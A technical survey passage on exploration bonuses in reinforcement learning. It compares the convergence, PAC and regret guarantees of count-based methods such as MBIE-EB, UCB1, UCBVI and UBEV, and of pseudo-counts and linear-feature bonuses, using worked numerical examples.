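Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use a faster-decaying bonus, β/(1 + n), to approximate the Bayesian policy. Here n also includes imaginary visits that represent the agent's prior beliefs. The Bayesian policy maximises the reward the agent expects over the next H steps given its beliefs, including the benefit of anything it learns on the way. With β = 2H², the agent is more than ε worse than this policy on at most about |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the Bayesian policy may not be optimal for the task, because it stops exploring when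 the agent doesn't expect further exploration to increase its reward within H steps, even if it hasn't found the best action.

Kolter and Ng also prove that a bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can leave the agent permanently suboptimal. For any bonus of at most β/nᵖ, with β fixed and p greater than ½, there is a task in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of optimal by a fixed amount on an unbounded number of steps.

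Their counterexample has two actions. The risky one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. The safe one gives a known reward slightly below 0.75, so it needs no bonus. Suppose the safe reward is 0.705 and the bonus is 1/n after n tries. After 22 tries of the risky action, its bonus is about 0.045. If at most 14 of those tries were rewarded, which happens with probability 0.16, the average reward is at most 0.636, and the risky action looks worse than the safe one even with the bonus. The agent then switches to the safe action. Because it no longer tries the risky action, that action's average and bonus stay fixed, so the agent never switches back and loses 0.045 per step on average.

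The actual risk is higher because the agent can also give up earlier. If the first two tries fail, which happens one time in sixteen, the risky action has an average of 0 and a bonus of 0.5, and the agent never tries it again.

The argument is sound apart from an incorrect exponent. In the published formula for the loss per step, the exponent 2/(2p − 1) should be 2p/(2p − 1). The two are equal when p = 1, and the correction doesn't affect the conclusion.

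However, the theorem fixes β first and then constructs a task on which that β fails. For a 1/n bonus, the loss in the counterexample is about 3/(64β) per step, which shrinks as β grows. A designer who knows the required accuracy can choose the coefficient accordingly. For instance, a bonus of β√m/n is at least as large as MBIE-EB's β/√n at every count up to m, and equal to it at m. The proof of MBIE-EB's guarantee still works with this bonus instead. Kolter and Ng conclude that no algorithm whose bonus decays faster than 1/√n can be PAC-MDP, but this holds only if the coefficient doesn't depend on the accuracy.

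Kolter and Ng tested their algorithm and MBIE-EB on a chain of five states in which the agent's action had the opposite of its intended effect 20 percent of the time. They tried many values of β, and 2.5 was best for both algorithms, although their theorem requires 72 for H = 6. With β at 2.5, their agent earned more than the MBIE-EB agent over 5,000 steps. They report that getting stuck on a suboptimal policy was not a large concern in this task, and describe their counterexample as a fairly extreme case.

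### Bonuses based on uncertainty

*Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (Lee and Oh, 2025) returns to a bonus proportional to 1/n and reports the sharpest known regret bound for tabular tasks. Regret is the total task reward lost compared with acting optimally from the start. The analysis allows the agent's estimates to fall somewhat below the true values. The bound is compatible with Kolter and Ng's counterexample only if the bonus coefficient isn't a constant fixed for all tasks and run lengths, because the regret of an agent that loses 0.045 per step forever grows in proportion to time.

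Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, extend this analysis to tasks that never end. They object to simply adding a bonus to the estimated reward, since the estimate itself is unreliable when the agent has little data. Their agent instead uses

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty measures how much the agent could still learn about a pair, and P is that uncertainty divided by its largest possible value. Suppose the uncertainty is η/√n, with a maximum of η. Then P is 1/√n, and the second term is η/n. After 100 tries, the agent uses 90 percent of the estimated reward plus 0.01η. This is again a 1/n bonus, and the theorem sets its scale η only after the accuracy ε has been given.

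Ma and Lee prove that the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε short of optimal is at most of order

|S||A|/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + |S|²|A|/(ε(1 − γ)²),

up to logarithms. For small ε, this matches the known lower limit for any algorithm. At γ = 0.99, the factor that depends on γ is at most a million, compared with a trillion in the MBIE-EB bound. They prove the result first for visit counts and then for Bayesian agents with a broad class of prior beliefs, provided the uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n. It is still a guarantee of near-optimal behaviour for a chosen ε.

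A Bayesian bonus can also go to zero without the agent finding the best policy. Caron and colleagues study information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. They prove that, under conditions that make the agent's beliefs converge to the truth, this bonus goes to zero as data accumulate, and a policy's value with the bonus approaches its value for the task alone. The convergence rate they derive, for continuous states and actions, is slower than 1/√n.

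In a small tabular task, information gain shrinks much faster. For an action with only two possible outcomes, the expected information gain from one more try after n tries is about 1/(2n) when n is large. A bonus equal to this gain times a fixed weight shrinks fast enough for Kolter and Ng's counterexample to apply. The agent can abandon the risky action after a run of bad luck and never collect the data that would correct its beliefs.

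## Confidence bonuses and regret: why low regret is not convergence

An agent that gives up a good action after a run of bad luck, as in Kolter and Ng's counterexample, needs a reason to try it again. One solution is a bonus that rises again while the action goes untried. This prevents permanent mistakes, but the agent also never stops trying bad actions.

### UCB1 and the arm it never gives up

The simplest setting is a bandit, a task with one state in which each action, or arm, pays a random reward with a fixed mean. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. UCB1, an algorithm that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, tries every arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest value of

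average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current step and n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. (The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses 3/2 instead of 2.) The sum is an upper confidence bound, meaning that the arm's true mean is very likely no higher.

Trying an arm shrinks its bonus, but each step the agent takes on another arm raises it slightly. If the agent tries an arm 100 times and then leaves it alone, the bonus is 0.37 at step 1,000, 0.53 at step one million and 0.64 at step one billion. The agent therefore eventually returns to the arm, however poor its average.

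Suppose there are two arms and the better one pays 0.1 more on average. After many steps the better arm's own bonus is close to zero, so the agent goes back to the worse arm whenever √(2 ln t / n) rises above about 0.1. This keeps n near

2 ln t / 0.1² = 200 ln t,

or about 2,800 tries by step one million and 4,100 by step one billion. (The better arm's remaining bonus lowers the first figure to about 2,500.) The worse arm's share of all steps falls from about 0.3 percent to 0.0004 percent. But around step one billion the agent still tries it about once every five million steps, and there is never a last try.

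Each try of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the agent's regret (the total task reward lost so far), and this total reaches about 410 after a billion steps. An algorithm has sublinear regret if its regret divided by the number of steps goes to zero. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual name for this property, "no-regret". The name is misleading because total regret can still grow without limit.

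Regret grows logarithmically only when the gap between the arms is fixed. As *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) points out, regret is much larger on the worst task for a given run length. If we ignore chance, UCB1's regret after a million steps is about 250 with a gap of 0.1, 1,100 with a gap of 0.01 and 430 with a gap of 0.001. With the smallest gap, the agent can hardly tell the arms apart, but it loses little by confusing them. The gap that produces the most regret shrinks roughly as 1/√T for a run of T steps, so worst-case regret grows roughly as √T.

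### UCBVI: the same idea with many states

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, apply confidence bonuses to Markov decision processes. Their algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), is closely related to MBIE-EB. The task consists of K episodes of H steps each, without discounting, and has S states and A actions. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step through its empirical model, adding to each reward a bonus of

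7HL/√n(s, a), where L = ln(5SAT/δ).

Here T = KH is the planned number of steps and δ is again the failure probability. The factor H appears because no episode can return more than H. Unlike MBIE-EB, UCBVI does not cap the counts, so the agent never stops learning from new observations.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after K episodes is at most

20H^(3/2) L√(SAK) + 250H²S²AL²,

where L now has an extra factor of H inside the logarithm. The proof uses the bonuses themselves to limit the regret. Because the agent's estimates are optimistic, its loss in an episode is at most the difference between its estimated return and its true expected return. That difference comes mainly from the bonuses along the agent's path and from estimation errors of about the same size. Over N visits to one state-action pair, the agent collects bonuses proportional to

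1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

The total over all pairs is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over the SA pairs, which gives 2√(SAT). The agent can therefore make large mistakes only by visiting poorly known pairs, and each visit to a pair reduces how large the next mistake there can be.

A second version of UCBVI bases the bonus on how much the estimated value of the next state varies. Its regret is of order √(HSAT) for long runs, which matches, up to logarithmic factors, the known lower bound for any algorithm. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removes the logarithmic factors for sufficiently long runs, using a variant whose estimates are not always optimistic.

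For example, with 5 states, 2 actions, episodes of 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the first bound limits the average loss per episode to 3.3 after a billion episodes and to 0.08 after a trillion. No episode can lose more than 10, so an average of 0.08 over a trillion episodes allows eight billion episodes in which the agent earns nothing and an optimal policy would have earned 10. The bound doesn't restrict when these occur, so they could include the last episode.

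### What regret and PAC bounds leave open

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) show in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that neither a regret bound nor a PAC bound implies convergence to optimal policies. They write Δₖ for the optimal expected return minus the expected return of the policy the agent follows in episode k. The agent's behaviour converges to optimal policies if Δₖ goes to zero. A regret bound limits the sum of all Δₖ up to some episode, whereas a PAC bound limits the number of episodes in which Δₖ exceeds one chosen ε.

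An agent that loses ε/2 in every episode never violates a PAC bound like MBIE-EB's, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms behave this way, because they stop learning once they have found a good enough policy.

Suppose an agent repeats the exit example many times. It leaves the room at once in every episode except those numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, in which it stays forever and loses the entire reward of 1. After a million episodes it has failed 20 times, so its regret is 20 and its average loss is 0.00002. That regret is far below what a √T bound allows, yet the agent will lose the entire reward infinitely many times. Dann and colleagues prove that this can happen under any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly. In their example, an algorithm that chooses medical treatments could have an optimal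 regret bound and still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment.

Real algorithms do something similar, if less extreme. For UCBVI to run indefinitely, the logarithm in its bonus has to grow with the number of episodes. Dann and colleagues say that this makes the agent try every action in every state infinitely often, as UCB1 does. Their argument applies to versions of UCBVI that allow an estimate to rise from one episode to the next. The published version has a rule against this, so a growing logarithm alone can't make the agent return to an action it has given up.

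### Why an agent can't have both guarantees

Dann and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, no algorithm achieves both sublinear expected regret and only finitely many mistakes larger than ε on every two-armed bandit.

Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in the low version of the task and 0.6 in the high version. In the low version, each try of arm 2 lowers the expected reward by 0.05, so a PAC bound with ε below 0.05 requires that, with high probability, the agent eventually stops choosing arm 2 permanently.

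The agent can distinguish the versions only by the results it gets from arm 2, and any results that make it give up arm 2 could also occur in the high version. For example, any particular sequence of 50 successes and 50 failures is 13 percent as likely in the high version as in the low one. An agent that gives up arm 2 after such a sequence would do the same in the high version, where arm 2 is better, and would then lose 0.05 per step forever. Even if the probability of this is one in a billion, the agent's expected regret in the high version eventually grows in proportion to time.

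The agent must therefore try arm 2 infinitely often with probability 1 in the low version to keep its expected regret sublinear in the high version. UCB1's bound on expected regret requires it to keep trying the worse arm forever.

The conflict disappears if the regret bound only has to hold with probability 1 − δ, because such a bound does not constrain the remaining runs. For example, an agent would satisfy it by playing the worst arm throughout a run with probability δ and the best arm throughout otherwise. An agent can therefore converge, provided the designer accepts a small chance that it settles permanently on the wrong policy.

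### UBEV: a bonus without a clock

Dann and colleagues call an algorithm uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with Δₖ > ε is below a polynomial bound for every ε at once. This does imply convergence, because for every positive ε the agent loses more than ε in only finitely many episodes, so Δₖ goes to zero. In a finite task where the agent follows deterministic policies, it eventually becomes exactly optimal, because there are only finitely many such policies and so a smallest possible loss above zero.

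To achieve this, they developed an algorithm called UBEV, which stands for "upper bounding the expected next state value". It plans optimistically before every episode, as UCBVI does, but with a confidence width of

φ = √((2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n),

where n counts how often the agent has taken the action in that state at that step of the episode. (For very small n, the double logarithm is set to zero.) The agent adds φ to the estimated reward and φ times the number of remaining steps to the estimated value of the next state.

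The formula doesn't include the number of episodes so far, so an action's φ stays the same while the agent doesn't take that action. The action's estimated value can then no longer rise just because time passes, so the agent can permanently stop taking it.

The bonus must still be large enough to cover the likely errors at every count, since the agent never stops updating its averages. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the error of an average of n samples keeps returning to the order of √(ln ln n / n), however large n becomes. A bonus of β/√n with a constant β will therefore be too small at some point. MBIE-EB avoids this by freezing its averages at the cap, which is also why it can get stuck. UBEV's bonus shrinks just slowly enough to need no cap. The double logarithm adds little in practice, rising only from 2.6 at a million tries to 3.0 at a billion.

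Dann and colleagues point out that a bonus of order √(ln n / n) would also give a uniform-PAC guarantee. Convergence therefore depends on the logarithm containing the action's own count instead of the total time. The double logarithm makes the agent learn faster. On randomly generated tasks with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned significantly faster than a version of UCBVI that differed essentially only in how the bonus shrinks.

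In the two-armed bandit with a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, an agent using UBEV's formula stops trying the worse arm after about 1,050 tries if the averages are accurate. Misleading averages can raise that number, but with probability at least 95 percent the agent never tries the worse arm more than about 4,300 times. An agent using UCB1 eventually tries it more often than that.

For the full algorithm, the number of episodes with a loss above ε is at most of order

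(SAH⁴/ε²) × min(1 + εS²A, S),

up to logarithmic factors. The regret that follows from this grows as H²√(SAT) for long runs, where T here counts episodes. (A recent bound of the same type, in *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026), covers linear features in deterministic tasks, down to an accuracy limited by how well the features fit.) The definition of uniform-PAC covers only tasks that consist of episodes, and Dann and colleagues leave tasks that never end as an open problem.

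### Limiting the loss at every step

Like an ordinary PAC bound, uniform-PAC doesn't limit when the bad episodes happen, so the last serious mistake may come after a billion good episodes. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter requirement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss at every step t must be below F(δ, t), a function that falls as a power of 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. The best possible rate is 1/√t, since a faster one would contradict known lower bounds on regret. At that rate, no loss above 0.01 can occur after about 10,000 steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

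This guarantee implies uniform-PAC, because a time limit on mistakes is also a limit on their number. UCB1 clearly can't satisfy it, as it returns to the worse arm forever. Liu and colleagues then ask whether a bonus like UBEV's is enough. They study lil'UCB, a bandit algorithm with the bonus

U(n) = √((ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n),

and run it on two arms whose rewards aren't random at all. The better arm always pays Δ more than the worse one.

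The agent tries the worse arm only when that arm's bonus exceeds the better arm's bonus by at least Δ. Each try lowers the worse arm's bonus, until it is only slightly above Δ and one more try would take it below. The agent makes that last try only after the better arm's bonus has fallen below the small remaining margin. Liu and colleagues prove that the last try comes after at least on the order of 1/Δ⁴ steps. At step t the agent can therefore still lose on the order of t^(−1/4), which is much more than t^(−1/2).

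With Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula implies that the last mistake comes no earlier than about step 145,000. Working through the algorithm's rule shows that it comes much later, at about step 1.6 billion. By then the agent has tried the worse arm 666 times, the 665th at about step 380 million.

Liu and colleagues leave open whether lil'UCB might still satisfy the guarantee at some slower rate. Their example rules this out if the same F must hold for every gap. After 665 tries, the worse arm's bonus is 0.1000696. Changing the gap from 0.1 to 0.10006 narrows the margin and moves the last mistake to about step 87 billion. A gap still closer to 0.1000696 makes the last mistake arbitrarily late, while its regret stays about 0.1, so no F that falls to zero can hold for all these gaps.

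Elimination algorithms avoid the problem. They keep a list of active arms, try these equally often, and drop an arm permanently once its upper confidence bound is below another arm's lower confidence bound. With K arms, Liu and colleagues use a confidence width of

w(n) = √(ln(4Kn²/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within this distance of its true mean. The best arm's upper bound is then never below another arm's lower bound, so the agent never drops it. An arm that is worse by Δ can't survive once 4w(n) is less than Δ. After t steps, the agent has tried each remaining arm about t/K times or more, so every remaining arm is worse than the best by at most an amount of order

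√(K ln(Kt/δ) / t).

The agent only plays arms on the list, so this limits its loss at every step, at nearly the best possible rate.

For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the elimination agent drops the worse arm by about step 40,000 even if the averages are misleading. If they are accurate, it drops the arm after trying each one about 4,400 times. UCB1 takes about three billion steps to try the worse arm that many times, so it loses less reward until then. Liu and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms typically lose less at first and that elimination overtakes them later. If a designer cares about total reward over a realistic number of steps, UCB1 may be the better choice even though it never converges in this sense.

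Elimination also works in Markov decision processes, but it is much harder because the agent has to eliminate entire policies. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are A^(SH) deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵ when S = 5, A = 2 and H = 10. Liu and colleagues prove a loss of order √(S³AH⁵/t), up to logarithmic factors, but acknowledge that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

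According to *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025), most convergence guarantees in reinforcement learning still concern regret or the best policy found during the run, and that best policy is hard to identify from data. Recent results on the last policy mostly address other settings. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves convergence for tasks with safety constraints, using safety margins that shrink over time. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) also treats constrained tasks, but its proof sets the temperature and the amount of data for an accuracy chosen beforehand. For two-player matrix games with d actions each, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) limits the distance from equilibrium to about √(d/t) in every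 round t at once.

### Reading out a policy without the bonus

If a designer only needs a good policy at the end of training, the agent's behaviour during training may not matter. The designer can compute the final policy from what the agent has learned and leave the bonus out.

Suppose training stops after a billion steps, just as UCB1 is returning to the worse arm. The agent's last action is wrong, but a designer who picks the arm with the higher average reward will almost certainly be right. After 4,100 tries, the typical error of the worse arm's average is at most 0.008, compared with a gap of 0.1 between the arms. Similarly, a designer can solve UCBVI's empirical model once more with all bonuses set to zero.

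A regret bound alone supports a weaker way to extract a final policy. If the designer picks one of the K episodes uniformly at random and keeps the policy the agent followed in it, the expected loss is the regret divided by K. In the UCBVI example above, this loss is at most 0.08 after a trillion episodes. The method requires no further estimates, but the policy it keeps was computed with the bonus, and the designer may have picked a bad episode.

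Switching the bonus off requires a different proof. During training, optimism corrects itself, because an agent that overestimates an action tries it and finds out. After the read-out there is no such correction. If an action has a mean reward of 0.3 but happened to pay 1 on its only try, a read-out by averages may choose it for good. The proof therefore has to show that the estimates without the bonus are accurate for every policy the read-out might choose, as well as for the optimal one. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the true value, then

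true value of the chosen policy ≥ its estimate − ε/2 ≥ estimate of the optimal policy − ε/2 ≥ optimal value − ε.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm for Markov decision processes uses this approach in every phase. It assumes a known reward function, so the agent only has to learn the transitions. While exploring, the agent ignores the task reward and seeks out the pairs with the largest bonuses, which are the ones it has visited least. It then estimates the task value of every remaining policy with the bonus set to zero and eliminates the poor ones. Requiring accuracy for all 10¹⁵ policies in the small example takes little extra exploration, because the bonus depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, which is about 35. Since the agent explores using only policies it hasn't eliminated, it loses less and less task reward while exploring.

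Best-policy identification requires only that the policy the agent outputs at the end be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Zamir and colleagues derive an algorithm for this problem from their regret analysis. In some regimes, the number of episodes it needs matches the lower bound, of order H³SA ln(1/δ)/ε², up to a constant factor. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result above, which concerns every mistake made during an endless run, not the quality of a single output policy.

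A read-out also can't make up for missing data. Suppose an agent in the exit example gets a bonus of 0.05 per step for staying, with γ = 0.99, and has never tried leaving. Removing the bonus makes staying worth 0, but the agent has no data showing that leaving is worth 1. Removing the bonus also doesn't help immediately if the agent stores only one value estimate per action, with past bonuses mixed in. The designer then needs a second estimate trained on the task reward alone, or stored experience from which to compute one.

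## Pseudo-counts: carrying the count bonus to large state spaces

MBIE-EB, UCBVI and UBEV all keep a table of counts for every state-action pair. In a video game, such a table is almost useless. Even if a designer shrinks every screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, about 10¹⁵⁹³ images are possible. Most of them never occur in play, but the agent will still seldom see exactly the same one twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that almost every count is then zero, so the agent can't use the counts to tell which screens are more novel than others.

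A count bonus may also fail to fade. If the room in the exit example had a clock whose display never repeated, every step would bring a new state, even though nothing that matters had changed. The bonus would stay at its starting value, which might be enough to keep the agent in the room forever.

### A count from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues replace the table with a density model, which uses the screens seen so far to assign a probability to every possible screen. A new screen can get a fairly high probability if it resembles earlier ones. Let ρ be the probability the model gives a screen just before the agent observes it, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same screen after learning from that observation. A large rise from ρ to ρ′ suggests that the screen was unfamiliar.

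To turn this into a count, suppose the model had arrived at its probabilities by counting. It would have met this screen N̂ times out of n̂, and one more observation would add 1 to both numbers:

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving these two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 0.0109, then N̂ = 0.01 × 0.9891/0.0009, or about 11. If the probability had instead doubled to 0.02, the pseudo-count would be about 1. The formula makes sense only if observing a screen never lowers its probability, a property that Bellemare and colleagues call learning-positive.

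The pseudo-count also depends on how fast the model learns. Take a simple model that moves every probability a fraction α of the way towards the latest observation. The formula then gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α.

If α shrinks as 1/(n + 1) after n observations, the pseudo-count equals the true count. If α shrinks only as n^(−2/3), the probabilities still converge to the right values, but after a million steps a screen the agent has seen 10,000 times has a pseudo-count of about 100. If α is fixed, the pseudo-count can never exceed (1 − α)/α, so the bonus never fades to zero. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaces the original density model with a neural network, notes that the theory requires the model's rate of learning to decay over time.

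### Montezuma's Revenge

Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus

0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01),

which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.015 at a pseudo-count of 11 and 0.0016 at 1,000. With a fixed α of 0.001, it could never fall below about 0.0016. In the exit example with γ = 0.999, that is enough to keep the agent in the room forever.

Their best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. The game gives few rewards, and most earlier agents had scored close to zero. The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values from the screen. After 50 million frames, the agent without a bonus had visited two rooms, while the agent with the bonus had visited 15 and scored 2,461 on average.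 By 100 million frames, its average was 3,439, higher than any previously published result, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

The result also depended on other choices. With the bonus, A3C, a different learning algorithm, averaged 1,127 after 200 million frames, but only 143 when the experimenters treated every lost life as the end of an episode. None of these figures measures how far the agents were from an optimal policy, since the experiment had no such policy for comparison.

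Bellemare and colleagues also tried a bonus proportional to 1/N̂. It did worse than 1/√N̂ over long training, and they suspect it faded too abruptly. That explanation would fit Kolter and Ng's counterexample, although their agents met none of the conditions of the tabular theory.

### What the tabular proof needs

MBIE-EB's guarantee requires a correct count for each action in each state, but the bonus in the Atari experiments depended only on the screen. Suppose the agent in the exit example has spent 10,000 steps in the room without trying to leave. Its count for leaving is zero, but the screen is familiar, so the bonus is about 0.0005 for every action, which is far too small for the untried one. Pseudo-counts can also be too low, which makes the bonus too large. In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, the agent was at the start about 140,000 times and reached the far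 side 1,285 times. The pseudo-count was correctly higher for the start, but both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts.

The proof also needs optimism, which depends on a large enough β. Bellemare and colleagues chose their β of 0.05 by trying several values, so nothing guarantees that the bonus covers the agent's errors. In a neural network, training on one screen also changes the value estimates for others, so a familiar screen can have a small bonus and still have a badly wrong estimate. MBIE-EB assumes the highest possible value for an action the agent has never tried, whereas a network extrapolates from other experience, and its estimate may be far too low.

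MBIE-EB's planning passes a new bonus back to all earlier states at once. A DQN makes small adjustments, and a standard update passes a reward back only one step. Bellemare and colleagues note that their DQN learned much more slowly than their density model. The bonus on a distant room may therefore fade before the network has passed it back to the start, leaving too little incentive to go there. The network can also retain a high value long after the bonus behind it has gone.

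To speed this up, they trained the network partly on the rewards the agent collected over the rest of the episode. Without this change, the agent still explored more than one without a bonus, but its value estimates and performance soon deteriorated. However, the rewards an agent collects reflect its mistakes, so a network that learns from them no longer estimates Q* exactly, even if the bonus is zero.

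A further problem comes from the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which deep agents repeatedly draw training examples. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) describes an agent that computes each bonus at the time of the visit and stores it with the experience. Suppose the bonus is 0.05/√n and the buffer contains all visits to the room in the exit example. If the network learns the average of the stored bonuses, that average falls below the critical value of 0.01 only after about 85 visits, whereas the current bonus does so after 25. This delay is temporary, and recomputing the bonus whenever the agent draws an example would remove it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists replay buffers, reward normalisation and value networks that learn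 from their own estimates among the features of deep learning systems that affect whether optimality guarantees still hold.

### Grouping states

Bellemare and colleagues were confident that pseudo-counts would support proofs like MBIE-EB's outside tabular tasks. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) examined the idea by letting the agent treat similar states as one.

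They first consider exact counts. The designer sorts the states into groups, and MBIE-EB runs as though each group were a single state. Suppose that within every group, the rewards for an action differ by at most η, and so do the probabilities of moving to any given group. With high probability, the agent is then within 3g of optimal on all but a limited number of steps, where for G groups

g = η(1 + γ(G − 1))/(1 − γ)².

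The limit on the number of bad steps grows with the square of the number of groups rather than the number of states. For the same accuracy, sorting 10,000 states into 100 groups therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 10,000.

However, the grouping may permanently limit how close the agent can get to an optimal policy. Ali Taïga and colleagues prove this with a task of three states, two of which share a group. In state A, action 1 gives no reward and action 2 gives 0.01, and the agent stays in A either way. In state B, action 2 gives no reward, while action 1 gives 0.01 and has a 1 percent chance of leading to a third state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The rewards and the chance of reaching the third state thus differ by at most 0.01 between A and B. If both states contribute equally to the group's averages and γ = 0.99, action 1 appears to be worth about 33 and action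 2 only 0.5. But an agent that keeps taking action 1 in A never receives any reward, whereas action 2 would have earned it a total discounted reward of 1. Further exploration doesn't help, because the agent can't represent a policy that takes different actions in A and B.

The guarantee also requires grouped states to be very similar. With nine groups and γ = 0.99, η must be below about four millionths to ensure that the agent ends up within 1 of optimal.

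Replacing the exact group counts with pseudo-counts adds another source of error. If the pseudo-counts are half the true counts, the bonus is too large by a factor of √2, and the limit on the number of bad steps doubles. Ali Taïga and colleagues call this over-exploration and regard it as fairly mild. If the pseudo-counts are twice the true counts, the bonus is too small, which they call under-exploration, and the proof can fail completely. In MBIE-EB's proof, the probability that the bonus ever fails to cover an error is at most δ/2, or 0.025 for δ = 0.05. With four state-action pairs, a cap m of one million and doubled counts, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 316, which is useless because a probability is never above 1.

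A designer who knew that the pseudo-counts never exceeded twice the true counts could restore the guarantee by multiplying β by √2. If the pseudo-counts also never fell below half the true counts, the limit on bad steps would grow by a factor of at most four. But such bounds may not exist, even for a sensible density model. For example, a model might divide a group's probability equally among its states. If a group of ten states accounts for 990 of the agent's first 1,000 steps, each state in it has ρ = 0.099, and another observation raises this by only about 0.000001. Each state's pseudo-count is therefore about 89,000, although the agent has visited the whole group only 990 times.

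The pseudo-count is too high because its formula assumes that an observation adds 1 to the count of one state, but this model spreads that 1 over ten states. The overestimate is much smaller if no group takes up most of the agent's time. When every group takes up at most a tenth of the steps, the pseudo-count exceeds the group's count by no more than about 22 percent. Ali Taïga and colleagues also derive a corrected formula, which requires updating the density model twice for each observation.

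To illustrate the danger, they constructed a task in which one action always gives a reward of 0.001 and the other gives 100 with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 on average. The agent has to keep trying the second action through thousands of failures. If its pseudo-counts grow too fast, the bonus may become negligible before the second action yields a reward, and the agent settles on the first.

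They also tested the bonus in a grid of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The agent learned a separate value for every position, but its density model treated all positions in a room alike. The bonus therefore attracted the agent to unfamiliar rooms but did not help it cross a room to the door. With too few random actions, the agent failed completely. With enough of them, it did well, earning more over the first 10,000 steps than an agent with exact counts and tolerating a wider range of β. But an agent that keeps taking random actions keeps losing some task reward, so a designer who wants an optimal policy has to phase them out eventually.

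### Known linear features

Between tables and neural networks there are tasks in which the agent can generalise and a proof still holds. Suppose that every state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its feature vector φ, and that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that Jin and colleagues published in 2020, is designed for such tasks. It estimates action values by linear regression and adds the bonus

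β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over all past steps.

I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. If each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, Λ contains the visit counts and the bonus becomes β/√(n + λ), which is MBIE-EB's bonus with λ added to the count.

With fewer features than pairs, experience with one action reduces the bonus on similar ones. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the agent has taken an action with φ = (1, 0) 99 times. The bonus for that action is now 0.1β, while an action with φ = (0, 1) still has the full bonus of β. If the agent has never tried an action with φ = (0.9, 0.1), the bonus for that action is still only about 0.13β, the same as if the agent had tried it 54 times and nothing else.

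In this setting the agent can justifiably treat the action as partly known. If rewards and transition probabilities are linear in φ, so are the action values, whatever values the next states have. The agent therefore has to learn only d coefficients at each stage of planning, and Λ measures how precisely its data determine them in the direction φ. With a suitable β, the bonus is at least as large as the error for every action, including untried ones, so the optimism argument behind UCBVI still applies.

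A deep network learns its features as it trains, which breaks the assumption that they are known and fixed. A screen that had the features (1, 0) early in training may have (0, 1) later. If Λ still contains the old features, the bonus in the example jumps from 0.1β to β without any change in what the agent knows. A designer can recompute Λ from stored experience, but that doesn't make values linear in the new features. Two screens that require different actions may also have nearly the same features, so visits to one remove the bonus from the other. The agent then faces the same problem as with states A and B.

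### Later ways of counting

Several later methods keep the bonus and change how the agent counts. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Tang and colleagues convert each state to a short code and count the codes in a table. States with the same code share a count, so a new state can start with a small bonus. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method by Martin and colleagues that applies a density model to features of the state and again uses a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the pseudo-count.

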